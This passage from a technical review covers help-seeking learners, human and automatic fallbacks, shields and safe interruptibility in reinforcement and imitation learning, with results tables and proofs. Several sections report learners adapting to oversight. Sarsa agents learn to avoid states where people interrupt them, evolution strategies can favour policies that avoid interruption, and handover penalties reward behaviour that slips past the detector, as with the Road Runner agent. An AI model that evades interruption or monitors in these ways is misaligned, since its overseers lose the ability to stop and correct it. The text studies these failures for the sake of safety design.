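To prevent a failure, the learner has to ask for help while the failure can still be avoided. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) does this for robots that learn by copying a person. The robot hands over control when the state is novel or when it is likely to fail. The program measures novelty by how much the actions chosen by several separately trained copies of the policy differ, and it judges the risk of failure from a learned estimate of the robot's chance of completing the task.

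The designers specify only a budget, such as 1% of steps. The program sets each threshold so that 1% of previously visited states exceed it. The robot regains control when its estimated risk has fallen below the median and its proposed action is close to the person's. These conditions are stricter than those for asking, so that control does not switch rapidly back and forth.

In the main test, a simulated arm picked up a ring and threaded it over a cylinder. The table compares ThriftyDAgger with three earlier methods and with versions that use only one of the two signals. The numbers of handovers and human actions are averages per successful training attempt.

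| Method | Who decides when to hand over | Handovers | Human actions | Success afterwards without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | Robot | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | Robot | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

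Part of the gain may come from training the robot on more human actions, but not all of it, because the risk-only version received nearly as many and did much worse. On a real surgical robot that wound a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and the method in which the person decides when to take over succeeded in 10, a difference too small to show which is better.

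Whether ThriftyDAgger saves effort depends on the cost of an interruption. Hoque and colleagues define the teacher's burden as

$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of handovers in an attempt, $I$ is the number of human actions in each, and $L$ is the time lost in switching attention, counted in steps. By this measure, an attempt costs $0.88L + 43.6$ with ThriftyDAgger and $1.46L + 13.2$ with LazyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger is cheaper only if a switch costs more than about 52 steps, when a whole attempt lasts at most 175.

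Ten volunteers then looked after three simulated robots at once and played a card-matching game between requests. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks, compared with 5.1 with the next best method, and the volunteers found 33 pairs of cards instead of 21. When the volunteers had to watch all three robots and decide for themselves when to step in, the robots completed 5.1 tasks, even though the volunteers had no card game to play.

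A budget limits the teacher's work but not the harm the learner can do. If 5% of states are dangerous and the learner asks only in the riskiest 1%, it acts alone in most of the dangerous ones. The budget is also only approximate, because each signal has its own threshold. The robot handed over on novelty at 1.15% of steps and on risk at 0.79%, nearly twice the budget in total.

### Asking too late

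An agent that is confident in the wrong goal may not ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied this in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent in effect learned to run to the right. In the test, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent ignored it. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. The mentor it could ask was a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places, so the study does not cover human errors or delays.

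The researchers first let the agent ask for help when it was uncertain which action to take, using five different measures of uncertainty. With each measure, the agent did better than it did alone, even when it rarely asked. But it mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and the level failed to end. It hardly ever asked when it came to the coin in the middle of the level, the only thing that had changed.

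Trinh and colleagues next trained an anomaly detector on what the agent had seen in training. It worked somewhat better, especially when its input was the agent's internal representation of the scene rather than the raw image. Yet asking at random moments did about as well as the anomaly detector, and clearly better than asking when the agent was uncertain. They suspect random requests helped because they came early in the level, before the agent could make its mistake.

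This result depends on the game. In CoinRun, help at many different moments can steer the agent towards the coin. In a game where a single action can be fatal, an agent that asks for help at a random 10% of steps will make nine out of ten fatal moves without help.

To find out how much better a rule for asking could be, the researchers trained two rules on the test levels, which a real team could not do. Both did far better than random asking. With the rule that used the raw image, the agent asked at 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. With the rule that used only the agent's internal representation, it asked more often without the coin (13.4% of steps) than with it (6.1%), and mainly near ledges. This is probably because the agent's network had never needed to represent the coin, since running to the right was always enough. A detector that relies on the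 learner's own network can therefore miss whatever the learner has learned to ignore, so it should also have access to the raw observations.

### People who step in while real robots learn

In HIL-SERL, a person watches the robot throughout training and takes over with a 3D mouse, so the robot doesn't have to ask for help. Luo and colleagues trained robots on tasks such as inserting a memory card into a computer, usually in 1 to 2.5 hours. The final policies succeeded in every test of the single-skill tasks, while robots that only imitated the same amount of human data inserted the memory card in 29% of attempts. The person intervened often at first and less as the robot improved. Luo and colleagues recommend short, specific corrections, because long ones that finish the task for the robot lead it to overestimate its chances of success.

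Much of this help has little to do with safety. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies three situations in which HIL-SERL needs a person. The arm may hover around one spot with ever smaller movements, it may keep moving away from the object because of wrong value estimates, or it may be about to hit an obstacle or get stuck. Only the last involves a risk of damage. The paper's system, AutoSERL, uses a single recorded demonstration to automate the help a person would give.

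Other teams automate more of the help. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes a program that calls a learned recovery policy when the robot's prospects keep getting worse, and reports 57% less human intervention than with HIL-SERL. In its successor, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the program learns during training which of three controllers to use: the learner, a correction that steers back towards a recorded demonstration, or a programmed sequence of movements based on the estimated positions of the objects. It occasionally switches off all help for a short time to test how well the learner now performs alone.

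Lin and colleagues compared the four systems on five real tasks, including folding a towel and plugging in a USB connector. They measured human effort as the share of steps under human control. The third column shows this share converted to time per hour of robot practice.

| System | Steps under human control | Human control per hour | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.0% | 32 minutes | 83.7% |
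| AutoSERL | 14.3% | 9 minutes | 73.7% |
| *UniIntervene* | 18.8% | 11 minutes | 83.7% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.77% | 28 seconds | 89.7% |

These figures do not give the number of interventions per hour, since 28 seconds could be one long takeover or a dozen short ones. They also leave out the time a person spends watching, even though all four systems relied on someone who could take over.

The figure for UniIntervene++ is low mostly because programs did the helping instead of a human teacher. Some form of help was in control for 56% of steps, and nearly all of it came from programs. When Lin and colleagues removed the programmed movements from two tasks, the robot learned nothing on either. The designers had therefore replaced the teacher's work with prior knowledge about each task.

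Humans helped less as the learner improved. In a ring-moving task, the learner's share of control rose from 36% to 91% while its success rate without help rose from zero to 88%. The remaining human takeovers in the five tasks came mostly early in training. Help declines more slowly when the task is harder. *Res-HIL* (2026) tested robots on inserting a peg into a hole. In the easy version, the share of time under human control fell as training progressed, but in the hard version people had to help for longer.

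### Slow, inconsistent and mistaken teachers

The same person often chooses different moments to intervene when shown the same failure again. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two robot operators 100 videos of failures, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would intervene. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds, which is 33 decisions for a robot that makes ten a second.

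People also tend to step in when a robot stops making progress, which is a poor sign of danger. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising simulated robot arms on three tasks. The quality of the robot's latest action hardly predicted whether a person would take over. People stepped in after progress had stalled or reversed for a while. If a robot is moving briskly towards its goal but might knock a glass off the table, a person watching may well leave it alone. This is a reason to combine human oversight with a risk detector.

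The corrections were often mediocre. A well-trained reference policy rated them below the actions in full demonstrations by the same kind of people. Once trained, the robot also scored other actions higher in the same states. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute this partly to there being different solutions that work equally well, such as grasping an object from the left or the right.

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, found that in 20 demonstrations of hanging up a decorative knot, people picked it up in much the same way, but their movements varied widely where the task required precision. A teacher may therefore be least reliable where a small error does the most damage.

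Many experiments use a program in place of the human teacher, which can hide all of these problems. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested how well different simulated teachers predicted the ranking of six learning algorithms with real people. A simulated teacher that stepped in when progress stalled reproduced the ranking exactly. One that reacted to single bad actions and one that stepped in at random matched it less closely.

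The success rates of the detector and the teacher multiply. If the detector raises the alarm in 90% of dangerous situations, the teacher responds in time to 90% of those alarms, and 90% of the responses are right, the system prevents 73% of the harm. Improving the detector to 99% raises this only to 80%, so a team should also measure the teacher's performance, for example by including some queries whose answers the team already knows.

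### When nobody answers

A learner that has asked for help needs something to do until the help arrives. In Hoque and colleagues' study, robots stood idle for 26 steps on average, even with the best method, because the teacher was busy with another robot. An arm above an empty table can wait, but a drone needs an automatic fallback that takes over and holds it steady until a person responds.

If no help is available, the learner has to find a cautious action by itself. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues study this in *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021) with a simple game. The agent sees a handwritten digit and picks one of eleven actions. Ten of them each name a digit and earn a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. The eleventh stands for asking for help and always earns 0.25, so it is the best choice when the agent is less than 25% sure of its best guess. After training on digits, the agent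 sees pictures of clothing.

An ordinary agent asks for help with less than 2% of these pictures, because at least one of the ten guesses nearly always looks promising. Mohammedalamen and colleagues instead train many neural networks to predict the rewards. The networks all predict 0.25 for asking for help, because it has always earned that, but their predictions for a guess vary widely when the picture shows a boot. The agent chooses the policy that does best under pessimistic predictions. In the most cautious version, it repeatedly draws 20 networks and improves the policy against the one that predicts the lowest reward for it. This version asked for help with 89% of the clothing pictures and 68% of the pictures of letters, but only 2% of familiar digits. The letters it didn't ask about tended to look like digits, such as "o" and "s".

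These rates apply when the agent plans for one picture at a time. When it had to find one policy that worked well for all the clothing pictures, it asked for help with only 29% of them. A network that is too optimistic about one picture may be pessimistic about another, so averaging over many pictures hides the worst case for each.

The next task removes the eleventh action. Naming digit $a$ now earns a reward of $a+1$ if correct and a penalty of $(a+2)/9$ if wrong. For a picture that could equally well be any digit, every action has the same expected reward of −0.1, so a learner that considers only expected reward has no reason to prefer one. But the penalty is 1.22 for a wrong "9" and only 0.22 for a wrong "0", which makes "0" the cautious answer. The agent has to work this out from the rewards for familiar digits. Mohammedalamen and colleagues report that their method learned to be cautious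 here too, and in a simple driving task that requires planning ahead.

The method deals only with uncertainty about rewards, and assumes that the agent knows where its actions lead. It also requires that some action has a tolerable worst outcome, and that the agent has enough experience to recognise that action. In the Heaven or Hell problem, a pessimistic agent rates both untried actions as equally bad, so it still has no way to choose.

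## Learning from a handover and returning to the goal

After a handover, the log contains two actions for the same step, the one the learner proposed and the one the fallback carried out. The training program has to learn from one or both. The system also has to decide when to return control to the learner, or whether to end the attempt instead.

### Storing the proposed or the executed action

Suppose a robot arm earns a reward of 1 for lifting an object from the middle of a table into a bin and 0 for any other action, with a discount factor of 0.9. One attempt goes as follows.

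1. With the object in the middle, the learner proposes a push to the right. The arm makes the push, and the object ends up near the edge.
2. The learner proposes a second push to the right. The detector blocks it, and the fallback pulls the object back to the middle.
3. The learner proposes the lift, and the arm earns the reward.

The lift is worth 1, so getting the object back to the middle at step 2 was worth 0.9. The program can credit that value to either action.

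| What the program stores for step 2 | Value of pushing near the edge | Value of pulling near the edge |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed action | 0.9 | no data |
| The proposed action, with a penalty of 0.2 | 0.7 | no data |
| The executed action | no data | 0.9 |
| Both, with a value of 0 for the blocked action | 0 | 0.9 |

If the program stores the proposed action, the network learns that pushing near the edge brings the object back to the middle, which is true only while the fallback is active. If the program stores the executed action, the record remains true without the fallback, but it contains nothing about the push. A network that already overestimates the value of the push, perhaps because pushing works well elsewhere on the table, then gets no data to correct the error.

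*Recovery RL* trains its task policy on the proposed actions for this reason. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely succeeded in Object Extraction. The safety critic, however, learns from the executed actions. If its data listed the proposed push at step 2 instead, they would show a push near the edge that led to no violation. Each successful rescue would then lower the estimated risk of pushing, until the detector allowed the push.

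In SEVI, Shithil and Liu store the executed action and leave the task's reward and learning algorithm unchanged. Li and colleagues also train on the executed recovery actions, and they prove that this improves the policy faster than learning without protection. The extra improvement is at least $p\,\delta\,(1-\epsilon)$, minus an error term of order $\epsilon$. Here $p$ is the average probability that the learner proposes a risky action, $\epsilon$ is the failure rate of the recovery policy, and $\delta$ is the margin by which safe actions are better for the task than risky ones. The proof assumes that $\delta$ is positive, which is false if the quickest way to the goal passes close to a vase.

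Goodall and Belardinelli describe a problem that relabelling does not solve. Early in training, an inaccurate shield may let through an unsafe action that earns a high reward, and the learner may keep proposing that action after the shield has improved. With relabelling, the value of the blocked action settles at whatever the fallback earns. In the example, pushing and pulling would both be worth 0.9, so the learner would have no reason to switch.

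RECREG therefore makes two updates after a handover. The executed action gets the ordinary update, and the rejected action gets a target of zero:

$$\text{target}(s,a) = \begin{cases} r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') & \text{if the shield allows } a \text{ in } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A value of zero discourages a blocked action only if rewards are never negative, which the convergence proof assumes. In a task like streaming, where RECREG's average reward was about −21, zero would make a blocked action look better than the allowed ones. Designers would need to use a value below the lowest possible return in such a task.

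### Putting a price on handovers

A penalty for each handover is simpler. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 lowers the value of the push to 0.7, so the learner will prefer to pull once it has tried pulling. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared methods that modify unsafe actions on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor. Training improved when they added a penalty each time the safety check intervened.

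The penalty also applies to false alarms, which can make the learner too cautious. Suppose a route is worth 1 but sets off two alarms on average. With a penalty of 0.2 per alarm, its value falls to 0.6, and the learner will choose a route worth 0.7 instead, even if every alarm was false.

A more serious objection is that the penalty rewards the learner for anything that reduces alarms, including dangerous behaviour that the detector misses. Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner agent found such behaviour that its blocker failed to catch. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, distinguish two forms of this incentive. The learner may steer towards situations in which overrides constrain it less, or it may choose actions that do not trigger them. A falling handover rate is therefore an improvement only if violations, measured independently of the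 detector, do not rise.

### Does the learner become dependent on the fallback?

The most direct way to find out is to train with the fallback and then switch it off. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) did this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. Run-time assurance is the engineering term for a monitor that overrides unsafe commands. The team trained 880 agents, ten for each combination of settings, and tested each final policy 100 times with the override and 100 times without it.

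One task was to keep a pendulum upright. In the others, a spacecraft had to dock with another in two or three dimensions, and the override enforced a speed limit that became stricter as the two got closer. Some agents received a small penalty whenever the override acted, which in the docking tasks was 0.001 per step, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. The table gives success rates for agents trained with PPO, an on-policy algorithm (one that learns from actions its current policy selects).

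| Task | Penalty during training | Success with the override | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The 2D agents had come to rely on the override with or without a penalty, but the penalty made the drop smaller. Dependence varied between agents with identical settings, so Hamilton and colleagues think chance is partly responsible. A team that trains a single agent therefore cannot assume it will be independent of the override.

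Agents can also depend on an override even when their success rate barely drops without it. The override in the table checked each action by simulating a backup controller. With another override, which used a safe region worked out in advance, 2D agents trained without a penalty docked in 85% of attempts with the override and 83% without it. But without it they broke the safety limits on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average attempt, while agents trained with the penalty did so on about one step in 703.

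The study also tested storing executed actions. PPO agents trained this way kept the pendulum up for only 65 of 200 steps once the override was off, and they never docked in the 2D task with the precalculated safe region. SAC, an off-policy algorithm that can learn from actions its current policy did not choose, mastered the pendulum when trained on the same kind of record. Hamilton and colleagues attribute the PPO failures to a lack of exploration near the safety limits. Another likely cause is that PPO's updates are designed for actions chosen by its own policy, and the override's actions were not. SEVI, which also stores executed actions, uses an off-policy algorithm.

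Across the experiments, agents trained with a penalty for violations but no override were consistently among the best. That approach is an option only where violations do no real damage; otherwise, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using the override with a penalty.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) trains controllers that also choose how long to wait before the next update. Disabling both the override and its penalty made results worse on all three test tasks. On Cart-Pole, for example, the average interval between updates fell from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds. Because the two were disabled together, the experiment does not show how much the learned policy depended on the override alone.

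### Safe interruptibility

People also stop robots for reasons unrelated to the robot's mistakes, and the robot should not adapt to those interruptions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns no more than 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to prefer the outdoor work.

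To keep interruptions from becoming part of the task, Orseau and Armstrong treat them as temporary changes to the agent's own policy $\pi$:

$$\pi_{\text{executed}}(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\, \pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(s)\big)\, \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $I(s)$ is the probability of a stop signal in state $s$, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy that takes over, such as stepping back from a cliff, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the signal takes effect at step $t$. An agent is safely interruptible if, for every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, some sequence of $\theta_t$ rising towards 1 lets the agent's own policy become as good in the long run as the best policy in a world without interruptions. This means the agent learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again.

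Two classic learning rules differ on this point by one term:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{t+1})$$

Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there. Sarsa values it by $a_{t+1}$, the action the agent takes next, which an interruption may have forced. Interruptions therefore lower Sarsa's estimate of every state that leads to them, but in the limit they don't change Q-learning's estimates.

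Orseau and Armstrong prove the difference with a two-state example and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay and earn 0.9 at every step, or earn 1 and move to the second state. There it can earn 1 again, but an interruption may force it to take an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, moving and earning 1 at every step is worth 2, while staying is worth 1.8. If at least half the visits to the second state end in an interruption, moving is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay, avoiding the state where people interrupt it. Their modified version, Safe Sarsa, removes this problem by replacing $a_{t+1}$ with an action drawn from the agent's own policy.

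The result for Q-learning holds if the program records the executed action, as in SEVI. If the program instead relabels the step with the proposed action, as *Recovery RL* does, the interruption looks like part of the environment, and Q-learning adapts to it.

The theorems also need assumptions that are awkward for safety. The number of states must be finite. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible states. It must also try every action in every state infinitely often, so some stop signals must fail, because an agent that people always stopped at the cliff would never explore there. One permitted schedule is $\theta_t = 1 - c/\log t$, with $c$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$, about 7% of stop signals would still have no effect after a million steps. A smaller $c$ reduces this share but slows exploration. Such a schedule would be unacceptable for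 an emergency stop, so a real system has to give up part of the guarantee.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy could be safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt later showed that one broad class of these methods is not. Evolution strategies, for example, compare whole policies by the total reward they collect, so they take every effect of an interruption into account and can favour policies that avoid it. Langlois and Everitt also showed that whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on whether its update uses the forced action. This corrected a common explanation of the original result, that off-policy algorithms ignore interruptions and on-policy ones do not. Safe-Sarsa-style updates are on-policy, because they use actions from the agent's current policy, but they ignore interruptions because they do not use the forced action.

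Langlois and Everitt point out that an agent that ignores interruptions will not learn to avoid damage to itself, since a broken motor, like an interruption, changes which actions it can carry out. For the same reason, it may never learn to stay away from a table edge where the fallback always rescues it, unless its reward or a penalty reflects the danger. Designers can resolve this by recording the reason for each handover, so that the agent can learn from a rescue from danger but not from a shutdown because of rain.

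### When to give control back

With a single risk threshold, control can switch back and forth rapidly when the risk is near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.2, the fallback might lower the risk to 0.19, after which the learner takes over and raises it to 0.21, and the fallback returns. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for robots that learn by copying a human supervisor.

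LazyDAgger builds on an older method, SafeDAgger, in which a classifier predicts whether the robot's action would differ from the supervisor's by more than a threshold $\beta_H$. The supervisor takes over when the classifier predicts a larger difference and hands back control when it doesn't. LazyDAgger starts a handover in the same way, but while the supervisor is in control, the program measures the actual difference between the supervisor's action and the one the robot would have taken. It returns control to the robot only when this difference is below a second, lower threshold $\beta_R$.

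The gap produces fewer but longer handovers. If each switch of control, to the supervisor or back, takes as long as $L$ actions, ten handovers of two actions each occupy the supervisor for the time of $20L + 20$ actions, while two handovers of ten actions each take $4L + 20$. In three simulated walking and running tasks, where a trained program acted as the supervisor, LazyDAgger reduced switches by 79%, 56% and 46% compared with SafeDAgger.

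Hoque and colleagues also had a real robot smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth, with a person helping and no further training. Each method had ten attempts.

| Method | Successes | Switches of control | Human actions | Robot actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | none | none | 119 |
| SafeDAgger rule | 2 | 53 | 34 | 108 |
| LazyDAgger rule | 8 | 21 | 43 | 47 |

LazyDAgger's rule required nine more human actions than SafeDAgger's but 32 fewer switches, so it saved the person effort if a switch took longer than about 0.3 actions. In five of SafeDAgger's attempts, the help ended too soon and the robot ran out of its 15 permitted actions. LazyDAgger failed twice, both times because the robot did not ask for help when it needed it, and a better rule for returning control cannot fix that.

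The same idea applies to a risk detector. The fallback might take over at a risk of 0.2 and keep control until the risk is below 0.05. LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the supervisor's actions during training so that the robot sees more varied situations, but doing this during a rescue at the edge of a table would be reckless.

A minimum handover time limits switching even when the risk score is erratic. A robot that makes ten decisions a second could switch to the fallback and back 300 times a minute, but only 28 times if the fallback must keep control for at least two seconds. The minimum should apply only to the fallback, because a minimum turn for the learner would delay the next handover. The learner gets no practice while the fallback is in control, and a minimum is unsuitable if the fallback is safe only briefly, such as stopping a car in a motorway lane.

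### When to drop the goal

Repeated handovers in one attempt may mean that the learner cannot finish the task from its current state. Simple systems use fixed limits to decide when to end an attempt. Besides the limit of 15 actions, Hoque and colleagues ended an attempt when more than half of the cloth was out of view or when the robot was about to reach for a point far outside the cloth.

A more flexible rule compares costs, like the rule for setting the alarm. Let $V$ be the value of completing the task, $q$ the chance of success if the learner resumes, and $C$ the expected cost of resuming, including time, further handovers and possible harm. Let $q_0$ and $C_0$ be the same quantities for a fresh attempt after a reset. The system then compares

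$$qV - C \qquad \text{and} \qquad q_0V - C_0$$

It takes the option with the higher value, or drops the goal if neither value is above zero. A team can estimate $q$ from how earlier attempts with the same number of handovers ended. If 7 of 20 attempts succeeded after a second handover, $q$ is 0.35. In the following example, success is worth 10 minutes of a person's time, resuming takes 2 minutes, and a reset with a new attempt takes 4.

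| Situation | Value of resuming | Value of a fresh attempt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One handover: $q = 0.5$, $q_0 = 0.6$ | 3 | 2 | Resume |
| Two handovers: $q = 0.35$, $q_0 = 0.6$ | 1.5 | 2 | Reset and try again |
| Handovers continue after resets: $q = 0.1$, $q_0 = 0.3$ | −1 | −1 | Drop the goal |

After dropping the goal, the system stops using the task policy, and the fallback only has to reach a safe state and wait there.

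An untrained learner hardly ever succeeds, so the rule would make it give up at once. To prevent this, designers have to add a value for practice early in training and reduce it as the learner improves. They also need a fixed maximum number of handovers, because estimates of $q$ based on a few attempts can be badly wrong. These estimates should come from records of past attempts rather than the learner's own value estimates, which may be too high for the action that keeps triggering the alarm.

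### Learning from attempts that end early

When an attempt ends at a handover, the program needs a value for the steps that would have followed. *Recovery RL* ends the attempt at a violation and counts no reward after it. If rewards are positive, this acts as a penalty, which can be large. For example, with a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a state from which the learner could continue forever has a value of 100, but the last step has a value of only 1 if the program treats the stop as final.

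With negative rewards, the effect reverses, as it would in Ainsworth and colleagues' method. A learner that loses 1 point per step loses 200 points in a full 200-step attempt, but only 10 if it gets itself stopped after 10 steps. Hamilton and colleagues therefore added 5 to every reward in the pendulum task, which made most rewards positive.

The program can instead treat the stop as a pause in the recording and add the estimated value of the next state, as if the attempt had continued. This suits time limits and shutdowns because of rain, but after a rescue from danger it would hide that the learner was about to cause harm.

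Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving interrupted attempts out of the data can also bias learning. Suppose a safe route always earns 0.8, while a risky route earns 1 when the learner completes it, but the fallback stops 40 of 100 attempts. Counting the stopped attempts as zero gives the risky route an average of 0.6. Deleting them raises the average to 1, so the learner will prefer the risky route, even though it needs rescuing more often there.

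## What can be proved about agents that ask for help

A proof covers every environment that meets its assumptions, whereas an experiment covers only the tasks and training runs that somebody tried. A proof can therefore show whether an agent could learn without first making a fatal mistake. Several such proofs exist for agents that ask for help, and they differ mainly in what they require of the teacher and in how the agent recognises an unfamiliar situation.

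### Regret and recoverable errors

Most of these proofs put a limit on regret, the reward an agent loses by not following some reference policy from the start:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t^*, a_t^*)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the agent's state and action at step $t$ of $T$, and $s_t^*$ and $a_t^*$ are those of the reference policy, which is usually the best possible one. An algorithm is called "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average regret per step tends to zero, though the total can still grow without limit. For example, if regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, it reaches 1,000 after a million steps, an average of 0.001 per step.

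An agent in a trap loses a fixed amount at every later step, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$. The Heaven or Hell problem shows that no agent can be sure of avoiding traps by trial and error alone. Most theory therefore assumes that the agent can recover from errors, either because the environment resets regularly or because the agent can get from any state to any other.

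Some work makes the same assumption less obviously, by comparing the agent with the reference policy on the agent's own states. An agent trapped in an inescapable bad state meets this standard, just as it meets asymptotic optimality, because the reference policy could do no better from there. *Where Should Learning Live?*, a 2026 analysis of regret in systems that adapt, proves that evaluating alternatives from the learner's own state can conceal irreversible damage.

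### Delegative reinforcement learning

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) measures regret against the best policy in an environment that may contain traps and is never reset. To compensate for this harder setting, the agent can let a teacher act in its place at any step.

The agent starts with a list of $N$ hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes how the environment responds to actions and how the teacher behaves. The teacher must never take an action that lowers the best reward achievable in the long run, and in every state it must take an optimal action with probability greater than some $\epsilon$. A teacher that chooses at random among the safe actions can meet both conditions, so the agent may end up performing much better than its teacher.

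The algorithm works as follows.

1. The agent draws a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities. For a fixed number of steps, it follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses still on the list. If the teacher would sometimes take this action under every one of them, the agent goes ahead.
3. If the teacher would never take the action under at least one of them, the agent delegates.
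4. After each step, the agent updates the probabilities and deletes any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.

As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, any action that passes the check is one the real teacher sometimes takes, and the real teacher takes only safe actions. The agent therefore learns which actions are safe from what the teacher is willing to do, without trying them first.

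Suppose an arm is considering a push towards the edge of a table, and two equally likely hypotheses remain. The teacher makes this push 10% of the time under the first hypothesis and never under the second. The agent delegates, and a single push by the teacher would rule out the second hypothesis. Each time the teacher does something else, the first hypothesis becomes less likely, and with $\eta = 0.01$ the agent deletes it after 44 delegations without a push.

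When the agent deletes hypotheses, it may delete the true one. The probability of this is at most $\eta(N-1)$, which is 9% for ten hypotheses and $\eta = 0.01$. Lowering $\eta$ to 0.001 reduces this bound to 0.9%, but makes the upper bound on the expected number of delegations, which is proportional to $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$, ten times higher.

Kosoy uses a discount factor $\gamma$ instead of a fixed number of steps, so the natural measure of time is $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that matter. With the best choice of settings, total regret grows no faster than $H^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations no faster than $H^{1/4}$. Ignoring constants, these bounds are about 32,000 for regret and 32 for delegations when $H$ is a million.

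However, the regret bound has large constants, including a factor of $N^{3/2}$. With ten hypotheses, four actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a leading constant of 1, it falls below the highest possible regret only when $H$ exceeds 32 million. Designers also have to fix $\gamma$ in advance, and the proof requires finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. This last requirement is hard to meet for a robot with a camera, because it hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice and nobody can list every way its surroundings might work.

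### Why a low average risk is not enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop the list of hypotheses and at first ignore reward altogether. In their model, the payoff $\mu_t$ at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of the payoffs:

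$$P(\text{no catastrophe}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, a_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the situation the agent observes and $a_t$ is the action taken. The agent never sees these probabilities. It learns only what the teacher would do, and only when it asks.

An average risk that tends to zero is of little use here. If an agent takes a 1% risk at each of 10,000 steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about $2 \times 10^{-44}$. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to tend to zero as the number of steps $T$ grows. They define regret as the logarithm of the teacher's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the logarithm of the agent's. The algorithm can meet this requirement because it knows $T$ and can be stricter from the start in a longer run.

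They first prove that this goal cannot be achieved in general. Suppose situations are random points between 0 and 1, and this interval is divided into many short sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe and which is slightly risky. A query in one section gives no information about the others, so the agent has to guess in every section where it has not asked, and it guesses wrong about half the time.

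If the number of sections is much larger than the number of queries but much smaller than $T$, these small risks add up. If the agent asks $\sqrt{T}$ times and the risk is the steepest the construction allows, the approximation in the proof puts its chance of avoiding catastrophe at about 2% over a million steps and 4 in a million over 100 million steps. The teacher never causes a catastrophe. So in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking at a steady rate forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

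### Asking when no similar case is close

Solving the problem also requires assuming that the teacher's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One standard measure of simplicity is the VC dimension. When each situation has two possible answers, this is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy for each combination of answers. A rule such as "stop above a certain temperature" has a VC dimension of 1. In the example with the coin tosses, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit. A finite VC dimension is enough if situations arrive with some randomness. A finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition, is enough even if an adversary chooses the situations one at a time.

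The other assumption, local generalization, is that the teacher's advice carries over to similar situations:

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

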